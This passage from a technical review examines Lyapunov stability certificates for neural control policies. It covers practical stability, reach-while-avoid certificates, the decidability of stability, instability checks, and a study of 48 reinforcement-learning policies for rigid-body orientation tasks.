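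They also describe finding an explicit formula for the case of zero weights as an open problem. The coefficients cᵢ provide one when the weights are constant, as the two-slope loop shows. If the weights vary with the state, the terms no longer cancel. The goal is still asymptotically stable, so some ordinary Lyapunov function exists, but this formula does not provide it.

### Settling near the goal

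Practical stability means that the state reaches a small set around the goal and never leaves it. To prove it, the engineer requires V to fall everywhere in the level set V ≤ ρ except inside a ball around the goal. Excluding the ball also removes the numerical trouble near the goal, because V now falls by at least some d > 0 at each step taken from outside the ball. A trajectory that stays in the level set must reach the ball within about ρ/d steps.

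That is not yet a proof of practical stability, because nothing limits what the policy does inside the ball. Consider this loop on the interval from −1 to 1:

x+ = 0.5x + 30 max(0, 0.1 − |x|)

Wherever |x| is at least 0.1, the loop halves the state, so V = x² falls everywhere outside a ball of radius 0.1. Starting from 1, the state runs through 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. That last state is inside the ball, and the next is 1.156, which is outside the interval, where nobody has checked what happens.

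The missing requirement, which Tariq and colleagues call entry, is that every state in the ball must move to a state in the certified level set. They prove that if V decreases outside the ball, entry holds, and no step leaves the region under study, then trajectories stay in the level set forever and always reach the ball. Convergence to the goal also requires that every trajectory starting in the ball converges. Entry is comparatively easy to verify because, if the policy is nearly right at the goal and the ball is small, V(F(x)) is close to zero in the ball and only has to stay below ρ.

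Guaranteeing that the state enters the ball still allows it to leave briefly and return, but V stays bounded during these excursions. Let m be the largest value that V takes in the ball or one step after a state in the ball. Once the state has reached the ball, it never leaves the set V ≤ m, because the next value of V is at most m from inside the ball, and V falls from anywhere else in the set.

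The cycling loop x+ = x − 0.1 clip(30x, −1, 1) has no Lyapunov function on any region around the goal, but V = |x| with a ball of radius 1/15 around the goal proves practical stability. Outside the ball, V falls by at least 1/30 at every step, so every trajectory that starts between −1 and 1 enters the ball within 28 steps. Inside the ball, a state within 1/30 of the goal doubles its distance, and any other state moves to a distance between 1/30 and 1/15, so the ball maps into itself. A ball of radius 0.05 cannot be the final set, even though V falls at every state outside it, because the state 1/30 lies inside and moves to −1/15, which is outside.

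A policy with an offset can meet the same conditions. The loop x+ = 0.5x + 0.01 settles at 0.02, and V = |x| with a ball of radius 0.03 proves that the state ends up within 0.03 of the goal. The proof does not require knowing where in the ball the system settles, or whether it settles at all. But a second fixed point outside the ball still prevents a proof.

In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier neural methods added a tolerance or excluded a small area around the goal without working out the consequences. They do so using Lipschitz constants. They verify that V falls by at least a fixed amount ζ at each step outside a box that extends ε from the goal in each direction, so a trajectory from x reaches the box in at most about V(x)/ζ steps.

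They then bound how far one step can carry the state out of the box. Let L₁, L₂ and L₃ be the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the policy and V, and suppose that the policy's output at the goal is within c₁ε of the action that holds the system there. The next state is then within c₂ε of the goal, and V is at most c₂ε there, where

c₂ = max(L₃, 1) · L₁ · max(1, L₂ + c₁)

If c₂ε is below ρ and a box of that size fits inside the verified region, the trajectory stays in the set V ≤ c₂ε from then on and returns to the small box infinitely often.

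This argument is sound, but its bound can be very loose for a policy that reacts steeply near the goal. In the cycling loop, L₁ is 1.1, L₂ is 30, L₃ is 1 and c₁ is 0, so c₂ is 33. With ε = 1/15, the bound places the final states within 2.2 of the goal, although they are within 1/15. The verifier can avoid this looseness by checking entry directly.

Wu and colleagues also prove that the final set shrinks to the goal as ε goes to zero, if the error in the holding action shrinks in proportion. They can meet this condition because they train the policy together with V. For example, when the holding action is zero, they can use a network without biases. But a finished policy has a fixed error e at the goal, so c₁ε must be at least e, and the bound c₂ε never drops below L₁e, however small the box.

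Long and colleagues also exclude a ball around the goal but do not add an entry condition. Even a complete proof of the conditions they check would therefore show only that trajectories reach the ball.

### Arriving without passing through danger

Some tasks are over once the system arrives. A spacecraft that has docked no longer needs its approach controller. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, certify policies for reach-while-avoid tasks, in which the designer specifies a set of starting states, a set of goal states and a set of unsafe states. Every trajectory from a starting state must reach the goal set and avoid the unsafe set. The certificate is a function V, together with numbers α > β and ε > 0, that satisfies

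A reach-avoid certificate V requires V(x) ≤ β at every starting state, V(F(x)) ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the goal set where V(x) ≤ β, and V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state.

Until the trajectory reaches the goal set, V stays at or below β, so the state cannot be unsafe. V also decreases by at least ε at each step. If V has a lower bound, it can decrease this way for only finitely many steps, so the state must eventually enter the goal set.

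V does not have to be zero at the goal, positive elsewhere or even continuous. Mandal and colleagues therefore fix V at one constant on the goal set and a higher constant on the unsafe set, and train a network only for the remaining states. The third condition then holds automatically. The second becomes easier to satisfy just before the system reaches the goal, because the next value of V is known to be low.

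No condition applies inside the goal set, so offsets and cycles there don't invalidate the certificate. But the certificate also proves nothing about what happens after the state arrives. For example, in the loop that jumped from 0.0625 to 1.156, if the starting states are the interval from −1 to 1, the goal set is |x| < 0.1 and the unsafe set is x ≥ 1.1, then V = |x| satisfies all three conditions with β = 1, α = 1.1 and ε = 0.05. Yet a state that starts at 1 reaches the goal set at the fourth step and enters the unsafe set at the fifth.

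Mandal and colleagues define the task so that a trajectory must never contain an unsafe state, but their conditions guarantee this only if the run stops when it reaches the goal set. Training that ends each episode there, as in the frictionless cart task, doesn't train the policy to act after that. To cover this later period, the engineer can again add an entry condition requiring every goal state to move to a state with V ≤ β. The trajectory then avoids the unsafe set forever and keeps returning to the goal set.

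### Guarantees from a finite number of runs

All these proofs need a model of the system. Without one, the engineer has only recorded trajectories, and a guarantee can hold only with some probability. Han and colleagues give an explicit formula for that probability. Their data are N independent trajectories of T steps. Let c(x) be the squared distance from the goal, capped at a maximum C, and let L be a function that lies between α₁c and α₂c. For each recorded step, they compute

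L(next state) − L(state) + α₃c(state)

Suppose that the average over all steps is at most −ε, and that T^(1−κ) is at least b₁/ε. The theorem then states that the system is mean-square stable, meaning that the expected squared distance from the goal goes to zero, with probability at least

1 − exp(−2N((ε − 2b₁T^(κ−1))/b₂)²)

Here b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)C and b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)C. The constant κ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the state distribution approaches its long-run form. The theorem assumes that this long-run distribution exists and is unique, and that starting states cover a neighborhood of the goal.

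No data can satisfy both conditions. Along a trajectory, the terms L(next state) − L(state) cancel except for the first and last values of L. Since L lies between 0 and α₂C, their average is at least −α₂C/T, so ε can be at most α₂C/T. But the condition on trajectory length requires ε to be at least (α₂ + α₃)C·T^κ/T, which is always larger.

Better constants would not remove the difficulty, because finitely many runs of finite length cannot distinguish a system that converges to the goal from one that settles a millionth of a unit away. With infinite data, the L terms cancel, and the condition in the theory requires only that the long-run average of c be zero. That requirement is meaningful, but a finite record cannot confirm it.

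A finite number of test runs can support a weaker guarantee, a limit on how often the policy fails. Suppose an engineer draws 1,000 starting states independently from a fixed distribution, runs the policy from each, and finds that every run ends in a small ball around the goal. If 0.3 percent of starts led to failure, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs would be about 5 percent. The engineer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the policy succeeds from at least 99.7 percent of starts drawn from that distribution. In general, N runs without a failure limit the failure rate to about 3/N with the same confidence. This method requires no Lyapunov function and works in any number of dimensions.

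The claim covers only the distribution that the engineer sampled and the length of the test. It does not rule out failure from any particular start. The engineer can remove the time limit with only a model of the system near the goal. If a verifier uses that model to prove that the system never leaves some small set under the policy, every test run that enters the set stays there permanently.

The same arithmetic applies when an engineer checks a certificate on samples. For each of 94 closed loops, Tariq and colleagues drew a million states not used in training. On 93 of the loops, no sampled state in the estimated region violated the conditions on V. For each of those loops taken alone, this gives 95 percent confidence that such violations make up less than about three millionths of the sampled ball. Violations could still exist, and a proof would have to rule them out.

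| Relaxation | What the engineer must show | What follows | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease over several steps | A weighted average of the next M values of V is below V(x) at every state except the goal | Asymptotic stability | Trajectories may leave a level set of V for a few steps, and verification takes longer |
| Practical stability | V falls outside a ball, and every state in the ball moves to a state in the certified level set | The state reaches a small set around the goal and never leaves it | Convergence to the goal itself |
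| Reach-while-avoid | V falls by a fixed amount at every step until arrival, and is higher at unsafe states than at starting states | The state reaches the goal set without first passing through an unsafe state | Any guarantee after arrival |
| Finite samples | Independent test runs from a fixed distribution of starts all succeed | With a stated confidence, a minimum share of starts succeeds within the length of the test | Certainty about any single start, and any guarantee after the test ends |

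## Does a failed search mean that the controller is unstable?

When a search for a Lyapunov function fails, an engineer can retrain the policy, settle for a weaker guarantee, or search again with better tools. The right choice depends on why the search failed. There are four possible reasons:

- The goal is not asymptotically stable, or some states in the region never reach it, so no Lyapunov function exists there.
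- A Lyapunov function exists, but not in the family of candidates that the learner searched.
- The family contains a valid function, but the optimizer did not find it.
- The learner found a valid function, but the verifier ran out of time or its bounds were too loose.

Only a lack of stability is a fact about the controller. The other failures can happen with a loop that converges from every state.

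*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives clear examples of failures caused by the verifier. In its program, a language model proposes certificates, and SMT solvers or the proof assistant Lean check them. The program verified certificates for 81 of 105 benchmark problems. SMT solvers alone left 22 of these 81 certificates unresolved, although they were valid.

### What stability guarantees

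A converse Lyapunov theorem guarantees that a continuous Lyapunov function V exists on the whole region of attraction if F is continuous and the goal is an asymptotically stable fixed point. The theorem does not apply to a policy with an offset, because the goal is not a fixed point, or to the halving system that stops just short of the goal, because its goal is stable but not asymptotically stable.

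The theorem does not guarantee that V is simple. V is typically constructed as an accumulated cost, like the one Tariq and colleagues use, so its formula applies the policy repeatedly to the states that the policy's earlier actions produced. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (Ahmadi and Parrilo, 2013) points out that the classical theorems place V only in very broad classes of functions, which a computer cannot search.

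*Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2021) studies polynomial systems with neural policies. It proves that if some twice continuously differentiable function V is at least ‖x‖² everywhere and falls by at least ‖x‖² at every step, then a polynomial with the same two properties exists on any bounded region. Korda could not show that exponential stability alone guarantees such a V.

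A failed search does not mean that the controller is unstable. The two-slope loop, which maps x to −2x when x is positive and to −0.4x when x is negative, is exponentially stable because every two steps multiply the state by 0.8. Yet no polynomial of any degree is a Lyapunov function for it. A Lyapunov function must decrease at every step, but close to the goal a positive polynomial behaves like its lowest-order term (cx², cx⁴ or another even power), which increases at least fourfold when x moves to −2x.

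### A stable system without a polynomial Lyapunov function

The best-known example of this kind comes from Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo. It runs in continuous time:

dx/dt = −x + xy
dy/dt = −y

The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² proves that every trajectory converges to the goal. With s = x²/(1 + x²), which lies between 0 and 1, its rate of change is

dV/dt = −2[(y − s/2)² + s(1 − s/4)]

which is negative everywhere except at the goal.

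No polynomial can replace this V, because x can grow exponentially before it converges. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) gives the exact solution, which implies that a trajectory starting at (k, k) reaches (eᵏ⁻¹, 1) at time ln k. For example, the trajectory from (11, 11) passes through (22,026, 1). A Lyapunov function must be lower at the later state, but as k increases, a polynomial grows exponentially there and only like a power of k at the starting state. If the polynomial does not depend on x at y = 1, the same argument works at another value of y. The paper also rules out ratios of polynomials.

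This obstacle does not arise near the goal. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) notes that a quadratic Lyapunov function exists locally because the linearization there is stable. For instance, x² + y² decreases wherever y is below 1, except at the goal.

Yarbrough and colleagues tested four programs on this system in a box with x between −100 and 100 and y between −10 and 10. Two produced certificates, in 19 and 175 seconds, and two reached the one-hour time limit. Fossil, one of the two that timed out, used a layer of squaring units, which can represent the quadratic x² + 3000y². That function decreases at every state in the box except the goal, so the system was stable and Fossil could represent a valid certificate. Its search therefore failed because of either the optimizer or the verifier.

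Even if V decreases along trajectories everywhere in the box, it does not certify the whole box, because trajectories can leave the box. For V = x² + 3000y², the largest level set that fits inside the box extends only to y = 1.8.

For other systems, shrinking the region doesn't help. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, give a cubic system that spirals around the goal. With r for the distance from the goal and θ for the angle, it follows

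dr/dt = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ)
dθ/dt = r²

As the angle goes from −45 to 45 degrees, the distance grows about 31-fold. Over the next quarter turn, it shrinks by a factor of about 714. The function r² exp(−5 sin 2θ) compensates for these swings and always decreases. Liu and Fitzsimmons proved that no polynomial varies strongly enough with the angle to do the same, even arbitrarily close to the goal. This disproved Ahmadi and Parrilo's conjecture that every stable system in this class has a polynomial Lyapunov function.

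### What the hardness results cover

Several theorems show that deciding stability is hard for an algorithm that must give the right answer for every system in some class.

Ahmadi and Parrilo prove that deciding asymptotic stability is strongly NP-hard for continuous-time systems in which every term is cubic. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. In their proof, they translate a logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables into such a system. Each solution of the puzzle becomes a line of fixed points through the goal, and the system is asymptotically stable exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Checking one proposed solution is quick, but there are 2ⁿ candidates.

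The linearization of such a cubic system is zero, so its eigenvalues can't determine whether the system is stable. The same paper shows that local exponential stability, which depends only on the linearization, is decidable in polynomial time for polynomial systems of any degree.

*Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Shevchenko, Liu and Liu, 2026) has since proved the stronger result that no algorithm, however long it runs, can decide asymptotic stability for all cubic systems of this kind once the number of state variables is large enough.

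*The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable* (Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, 2001) gives the main result for discrete time. A saturated linear system has the form x+ = sat(Ax), where sat limits each entry to the range from −1 to 1. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every rational matrix A, whether the goal is globally asymptotically stable. The problem is still undecidable if the starting states are restricted to the box from −1 to 1, because every trajectory enters that box after one step. Local stability is easy to decide from the eigenvalues of A.

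In the theorem, the number of state variables can vary. For continuous piecewise affine systems, Blondel and colleagues prove undecidability with only three state variables. *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems* (2000) shows that two are enough if the map may be discontinuous. Korda points out that a small ReLU network can reproduce sat exactly, so the problem is also undecidable for linear systems with ReLU policies. Löfberg's *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) extends the result to model predictive control, even with three state variables and six inputs.

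Yarbrough and colleagues prove co-NP-completeness for a different task, checking a ReLU certificate V that has already been found. They prove it separately for checking that V is positive and that it decreases. A violation is quick to confirm once found, but no known algorithm can always find one, or rule one out, in polynomial time. The theorem does not concern whether the system is stable or whether another V would be easier to check.

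None of these theorems implies that a particular policy is hard to certify. The loop x+ = sat(0.5x) belongs to the undecidable class, yet V = x² immediately certifies its stability. Ahmadi and Parrilo explain that hardness proofs show only that hard cases exist when the number of variables is large, often without identifying one or showing that any exist at practical sizes. Undecidability does imply that, for any fixed set of sound axioms, there is an unstable saturated system whose instability cannot be proved from those axioms, but it does not imply that a given trained policy produces such a system.

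Korda also generated random linear systems with random ReLU networks and searched for a quadratic V that could depend on the networks' internal outputs as well as the state. The search found one for every stable system, with up to 50 state variables. The networks were untrained and had no biases, so this is weak evidence about trained policies, but it shows that worst-case theory can be a poor guide to typical cases.

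In practice, the theorems mean that no formula can give a certificate size that is always large enough for a stable loop in an undecidable class. If one could, a failed search at that size would prove instability, and the problem would be decidable.

For saturated systems, Blondel and colleagues describe a procedure that eventually confirms every stable case. It first checks that the eigenvalues of A are below 1 in absolute value. Then it computes the image of the box from −1 to 1 after each step and stops when that image lies strictly inside the box, where the limits have no effect. If the loop is unstable, the procedure runs forever, and an engineer who interrupts it cannot tell whether the loop is stable.

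### What proves instability

Proving instability requires evidence about the closed loop itself. One bad trajectory, or one family of them, can be enough, whereas proving stability requires a bound on all trajectories. *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Korda, 2026) uses this asymmetry in its proof. Four findings can rule out a certificate.

If F(0) is not zero, the goal is not a fixed point, so it cannot be asymptotically stable. The loop may still converge to a nearby state.

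If F(0) = 0 and the linearized loop has a spectral radius above 1, the goal is unstable, and no Lyapunov function exists on any region around it. If the spectral radius is exactly 1, the linearization can't determine whether the goal is stable.

No region that contains a second fixed point or a cycle can have a certificate. If the fixed point or cycle lies away from the goal, a smaller region that excludes it may still have one. Searching only for cycles can miss instability, because Blondel and colleagues prove that some unstable saturated systems have no cycle apart from the goal itself.

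An escaping trajectory that later returns does not prove that the loop fails to converge. In the system of Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo, x rises from 11 to more than 22,000 and still returns to zero. The engineer therefore needs a trapping set, which lies a positive distance from the goal and which F maps into itself. Under the earlier policy u = −0.5x + ReLU(x − 1.2), with actions limited to 1, the states from 4.4 upward form such a set, so no trajectory that enters it reaches the goal.

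Ordinary simulation cannot prove any of this, because rounding can change the outcome completely. For example, starting from 0.1, the loop x+ = min(2x, 2 − 2x) on the interval from 0 to 1 produces the exact sequence 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and so on, which never reaches zero. In double-precision arithmetic, the same loop reaches exactly zero at step 56 and stays there. The computer stores 0.1 as a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2, and each step halves that denominator until the state is a whole number.

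Interval arithmetic makes numerical findings rigorous by replacing each number with an interval that contains it, then rounding the lower end down and the upper end up after every operation. The final interval therefore always contains the exact result. If the interval for F(0) runs from 0.0099 to 0.0101, F(0) cannot be zero, but if the interval contains zero, the test is inconclusive. Proving that F(0) is exactly zero requires algebra or exact fractions, and Löfberg notes that this check is always possible for piecewise affine maps with rational coefficients.

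The same method can prove that the spectral radius is above 1. Let A be the matrix of the linearized loop. If the computed interval for det(I − A) lies entirely below zero, A has a real eigenvalue above 1. If the interval for det(I + A) does, A has a real eigenvalue below −1. If |det A| is above 1, some eigenvalue is above 1 in absolute value. With two state variables, at least one of these three inequalities holds whenever the spectral radius is above 1.

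In one dimension, a change of sign in F(x) − x is enough to prove that a continuous F has a fixed point. With the policy u = −0.5x + ReLU(x − 1.2), the state 2.3 moves down to 2.25 and the state 2.5 moves up to 2.55. Since F is continuous, there is a fixed point between them. Both moves are far larger than any rounding error, so the proof does not require computing the exact fixed point, 2.4.

In higher dimensions, engineers can use the interval Newton method. For a box X with center m, let G(x) = F(x) − x, and let J be a matrix of intervals that contains every slope of G in the box. If every value of

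m − J⁻¹G(m)

lies inside X, the box contains exactly one fixed point. Replacing F with n steps of the loop finds cycles in the same way. This is usually better than following a long trajectory with intervals, because they can widen at every step. In the loop that starts from 0.1, their width doubles each time, and after about 50 steps they cover most of the range from 0 to 1.

### An order for the checks

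An engineer can save effort by starting with the tests that are cheap and can prove instability.

1. Evaluate F(0) with interval arithmetic. If the result excludes zero, stop looking for a certificate centered on the goal. Find the state where the loop settles, then correct the policy, move the certificate, or prove practical stability.
2. Linearize the loop at the goal, unless a boundary between pieces of the policy passes through it. A spectral radius above 1 proves instability. A spectral radius below 1 proves asymptotic stability and guarantees that a quadratic V works close to the goal, so any later failure concerns only the size of the region.
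3. Simulate from many states in the region. If some runs do not converge, look for a second fixed point, a cycle or a trapping set, and verify it. Then shrink the region or retrain the policy.
4. Test V on newly sampled states. If it fails, either the family or the optimizer may be at fault. When V is linear in its parameters, a linear program can tell them apart. For a neural V, try a larger network and different starting weights.
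5. If V passes on the samples but the verifier rejects it, recompute the change in V at the reported counterexample. If V really fails there, return to step 4. If the counterexample is false or the verifier timed out, use smaller boxes, another verifier, or a separate proof near the goal.

For the loop with an offset, x+ = 0.5x + 0.01, F(0) is 0.01, so no Lyapunov function centered on the goal, x = 0, exists. A certificate centered on 0.02, where the loop settles, still works.

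The cycling loop, x+ = x − 0.1 clip(30x, −1, 1), passes the first step because F(0) = 0. The second step finds a slope of −2 at the goal, which proves instability, so no larger network or longer search can find a Lyapunov function. The interval Newton method cannot prove the cycle directly, because two iterations of the loop return every state near 0.05 to itself and leave no single solution to isolate. Exact fractions can prove it, since 1/20 moves to −1/20 and back.

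The two-slope loop also has F(0) = 0, but a boundary passes through its goal, so the eigenvalue test does not apply. Simulations converge from every starting state. If the learner searches for V = px², the sampled state x = 1 gives the condition 4p < p, which no positive p satisfies. This one sample rules out every V of this form, even though the policy is stable.

The remedy is a larger family, and the earlier certificate with a different weight on each side of the goal belongs to one.

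## What did a test of 48 trained policies find?

Tariq and colleagues ran most of these checks on 48 policies they had trained by reinforcement learning and then kept fixed. None held the system exactly at the goal. After a simple correction, 39 passed a numerical stability test, and for most of those the squared distance to the goal already worked as V.

### The task

The policies bring a rigid body to a chosen orientation or pose (position and orientation together), in two or three dimensions. The task has four versions: planar rotation, with one coordinate; rotation in space, with three; planar poses, with three; and poses in space, with six.

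The motion is purely kinematic. At each step the policy picks a small displacement and the body moves by exactly that amount, with no mass or momentum. One step can turn the body by at most 18 degrees. For poses, the limit per step is 0.351 for rotation in radians and translation combined. An action of zero leaves the body where it is, so zero is the action that keeps it at the goal.

A controller for this task is easy to write by hand. It can move straight toward the goal, as far as the limit allows, and cover a half turn in ten steps, with the squared distance to the goal falling at every step.

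Tariq and colleagues trained three policies per task with each of four algorithms: PPO, SAC, TD3 and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an older relative of PPO that limits how much each update can change the policy. The penalty at each step was the distance to the goal rather than its square, which makes small permanent errors count for more. Every episode ran for 50 steps, so training also covered staying at the goal. The policy networks were small and used smooth tanh units, including at the output, so no boundary between flat pieces can pass through the goal, and the eigenvalue test applies.

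### Offsets and the stability test

None of the 48 policies output zero action at the goal. The smallest action there was 0.0017, on a scale where 1 is the limit for each output, and it came from a TRPO policy that typically settled 0.03 degrees from the target orientation. A PPO policy for the same task had an output of 0.17 at the goal, which turns the body by 3 degrees, and it settled 2.8 degrees away. Either offset rules out a Lyapunov function centered on the goal, though few engineers would notice the first.

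The researchers then subtracted each policy's output at the goal, estimated the linearized loop by finite differences, and kept the policies whose linearized loop had a spectral radius of at most 0.99. The 39 that passed had radii between 0.02 and 0.87, so the result does not depend on the exact threshold. For these policies, the subtraction changed the displacement by at most 17 percent of the longest step.

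| Algorithm | Planar rotation | Rotation in space | Planar pose | Pose in space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3 of 3 pass | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| TRPO | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SAC | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| TD3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The discount factor alone does not explain this pattern. SAC had the highest discount factor, 0.975, and failed on every pose in space, while PPO and TRPO passed everywhere with 0.916. TD3 had a discount factor of 0.823. The algorithms also differed in other ways. For example, PPO and TRPO trained for 400,000 steps, while SAC and TD3 trained for 128,000.

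The nine policies that failed also had the lowest returns on their tasks. For poses in space, they scored between −4.5 and −5.4, while the six that passed scored between −2.9 and −3.3, so a low return was a useful sign of instability here. Returns did not reveal the smallest offsets, because an error of 0.03 degrees lowers the return by less than 0.01 over a whole episode.

### Six policies that hover near the goal

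The six SAC and TD3 policies for poses in space came within about 8 to 10 degrees of the target orientation but never reached the goal. After the subtraction, their spectral radii were 3.5 to 4.6 for SAC and 5.0 to 14.3 for TD3. Subtraction cannot lower these radii because it leaves the slope unchanged. With a radius of 4, a small error can quadruple at each step until the limit on step length applies.

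The reported errors suggest that these policies were stepping back and forth across the goal, as in the earlier cycling loop. Combining the median rotation and translation errors of each SAC policy gives a distance of 0.176 or 0.177, and half of the longest step (0.351) is 0.176. A policy that always takes a full step toward the goal would stay at about this distance on average, because from a distance r it overshoots to 0.351 − r on the other side and then returns.

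The returns fit this explanation too. Hovering half a step away lowers the return by 0.05 per step, or 2.0 over 40 steps, and the SAC policies scored about 2.4 below the hand-written controller. The TD3 policies hovered slightly farther out, at 0.18 to 0.22. Proving that a cycle exists would require the trajectories, not just the medians.

Schuck, Samy and Schoellig (2025), in *A Primer on SO(3) Action Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe policies that oscillate indefinitely near the goal in a similar rotation task. They attribute the oscillation to the randomness bonus in PPO and SAC, which favors large actions and so leaves very small rotations underexplored. Their remedy is to scale the network's output to the permitted range. Tariq and colleagues already did this, and TD3 has no such bonus, so at least the TD3 failures must have another cause.

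### Three policies with saturated outputs

The other three failures are TD3 policies for rotations, one planar and two in space. All three have a spectral radius of 1.000. The planar policy has one output, and its output vector at the goal has a length of 1.00, where the maximum is 1. The other two policies have three outputs each, and their vectors have lengths of 1.43 and 1.73, where the maximum is √3, or about 1.732. Tariq and colleagues infer, but do not prove, that the tanh outputs are saturated, meaning stuck near −1 or 1.

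The slope of tanh at an output a is 1 − a², which is 0.19 at 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99. When the slope is almost zero, moving the body slightly barely changes the action. The linearized loop is then close to x+ = x, which has a spectral radius of 1. A single saturated output is enough to bring the spectral radius close to 1, because errors in that coordinate no longer shrink.

The reported lengths allow a partial check, since the slopes of m tanh outputs sum to m minus the squared length of the output vector. For the planar policy, the length is 1.0000 to four decimals, so the slope is at most about 0.0001. To bring the radius down to 0.99, the tanh input would have to change by more than 300 per radian. For the policy with length 1.7292, the three slopes sum to only 0.01. So both policies are certainly saturated at the goal.

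The length of 1.4293 is less conclusive, because it leaves a total slope of 0.96. Two outputs at ±1 and a third at 0.21 would give this length, but so would three outputs at 0.83, none of them saturated. The radius of 1.000 makes the first combination more likely.

Subtraction makes a saturated policy worse. Suppose the planar policy outputs 1 at the goal. Subtracting 1 leaves outputs between −2 and 0, so the corrected policy can turn the body in only one direction. Where the original policy pushed the other way at full strength, the corrected policy does almost nothing, and the body stays where it is. The original policy brought the body to about 9 degrees from the goal, again half of the longest step.

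Saturation can begin during training. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) explains that a high learning rate can push a tanh output to its limit, where the training signal almost vanishes and the output cannot recover. But in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, ordinary SAC still learned to switch between near-limit actions on the cart task and came within about 4 percent of the best possible time, averaged over ten runs.

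The choice of network may have contributed. Tariq and colleagues trained policies with two layers of 64 tanh units, but used learning rates that Schuck and colleagues had tuned for TD3 networks with three layers of 256 ReLU units. On rotations in space, TD3 scored −3.5 with the larger networks, with a standard deviation of 0.3 over 50 runs, and −3.5, −8.0 and −9.2 in the three runs with the smaller ones. The exploration noise also differed, so this comparison doesn't show whether the networks caused the lower scores.

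### When squared distance is enough

For the 39 remaining policies, Tariq and colleagues estimated certified regions inside a ball around the goal. The ball includes rotations of up to 157.5 degrees and contains between 65 and 88 percent of the training starts, depending on the task. They compared three choices of V: a network trained to approximate the policy's accumulated cost, the squared distance to the goal, and a quadratic function computed from the linearized loop.

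The same procedure set the level ρ for each V. It first tested 1.2 million states and placed ρ just below the lowest value of V at any violation. It then took 32,768 states inside the region and moved them in the direction that made a violation more likely. If this found new violations, it lowered ρ and searched again, until a round found none. The whole search ran twice.

On 31 of the 39 policies, all three functions covered the entire ball to within 0.01 percentage points. Once the offset was gone, a formula that could be written down before training did as well on these policies as a trained neural certificate.

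The simplicity of the task helps explain this, because a body without momentum can always move straight toward the goal. If a body has momentum and is drifting away, it keeps drifting for a while under any policy, so its squared distance has to rise first. The result is good evidence that a neural policy does not always need a complicated V, but squared distance would probably work less often on a pendulum or an aircraft.

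On the other eight policies, the learned V covered more than either quadratic, and on six of them the difference was more than one percentage point. For one PPO policy for planar poses, the certified region contained 82 percent of training starts with the learned V and 60 percent with either quadratic. The largest gap was for a TD3 policy for rotations in space, where the learned V covered the whole ball and the quadratics covered less than 0.01 percent of starts. Every sampled training start in the ball converged under all 39 policies, so the small regions were due to the choice of V, not instability.

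The policy's own critic performed much worse. The researchers tested the critics of PPO and TRPO policies on 50 closed loops, including some with the actuator errors described below, and found no certified region for 48 of them. For one of the other two, the region contained only one of 200,000 starts, and for the other it contained 0.3 percent of starts, but the entry condition failed at every sampled state near the goal in the latter case.

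### Recomputing the region after an actuator error

Tariq and colleagues simulated faulty actuators with gains (factors that scale the command) from 0.5 to 1.5, separate gains for each axis, and misalignments of 5 to 40 degrees. They did not retrain any policy.

Near the goal, the effect of a gain k is easy to calculate. If λ is an eigenvalue of the original linearized loop, the new one is

1 + k(λ − 1)

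An eigenvalue of −0.2 becomes −0.8 at k = 1.5 and reaches −1, the edge of stability, at k = 1.67. Misalignment also slows convergence. If a policy normally cancels a small error in one step, turning its push by an angle θ leaves a fraction 2 sin(θ/2) of the error, which is 68 percent at 40 degrees and all of it at 60. All 300 screened loops passed the stability test, with radii below 0.80.

They then selected the 55 loops on which the better quadratic missed at least 5 percentage points of the starts that converged within the ball. The comparison therefore covers only cases where the simple methods did badly. On the other 245 loops, the better quadratic missed less than 5 points, at least on the screening samples. Of the 55 selected loops, 44 came from just five policies, which the quadratics had already covered poorly without any actuator error.

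On all 55 loops, the learned V gave a larger region than either quadratic, with a median gain of about 24 percentage points. Against a network trained only with the usual hinge loss, it won on 49 loops, tied on five and lost on one. On eight loops for poses in space, the hinge-trained network gave no region. Fitting the accumulated cost thus worked considerably better on difficult loops than only penalizing violations.

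Misalignment often made the old regions invalid. Sampled states in the old region violated the Lyapunov conditions on 21 of 32 misaligned loops, including all 16 with an error of 30 or 40 degrees. Every sampled start in those regions still converged, although the old certificates no longer proved convergence.

Training a new V or refitting an old one took 2.5 to 6.7 hours per loop on two processor threads. On 14 of the 55 loops, the old V needed only a new level, which took 41 to 156 minutes. Computing the accumulated cost by simulating 3,000 steps from each sampled state took 18 to 48 minutes, so simulation gives a rough estimate of the region faster.

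Searching for violations is faster with the learned V than with the simulated cost, because each check needs only one step of the closed loop. One round of the search took about 26 minutes with the learned V, and Tariq and colleagues estimate that it would take about eight days with the simulated cost.

### What they proved and what they sampled

Formal proofs exist only for the 11 planar rotation policies that passed the stability test. The state in this task is a single angle, so the researchers could divide the ball into 16,384 intervals and bound F and V on each with interval arithmetic, splitting any interval that failed. They subtract a constant from the policy to make F(0) exactly zero, and the bounds account for this constant. They proved separately that each step near the goal reduces the distance to it, so the convergence proof does not exclude a neighborhood of the goal.

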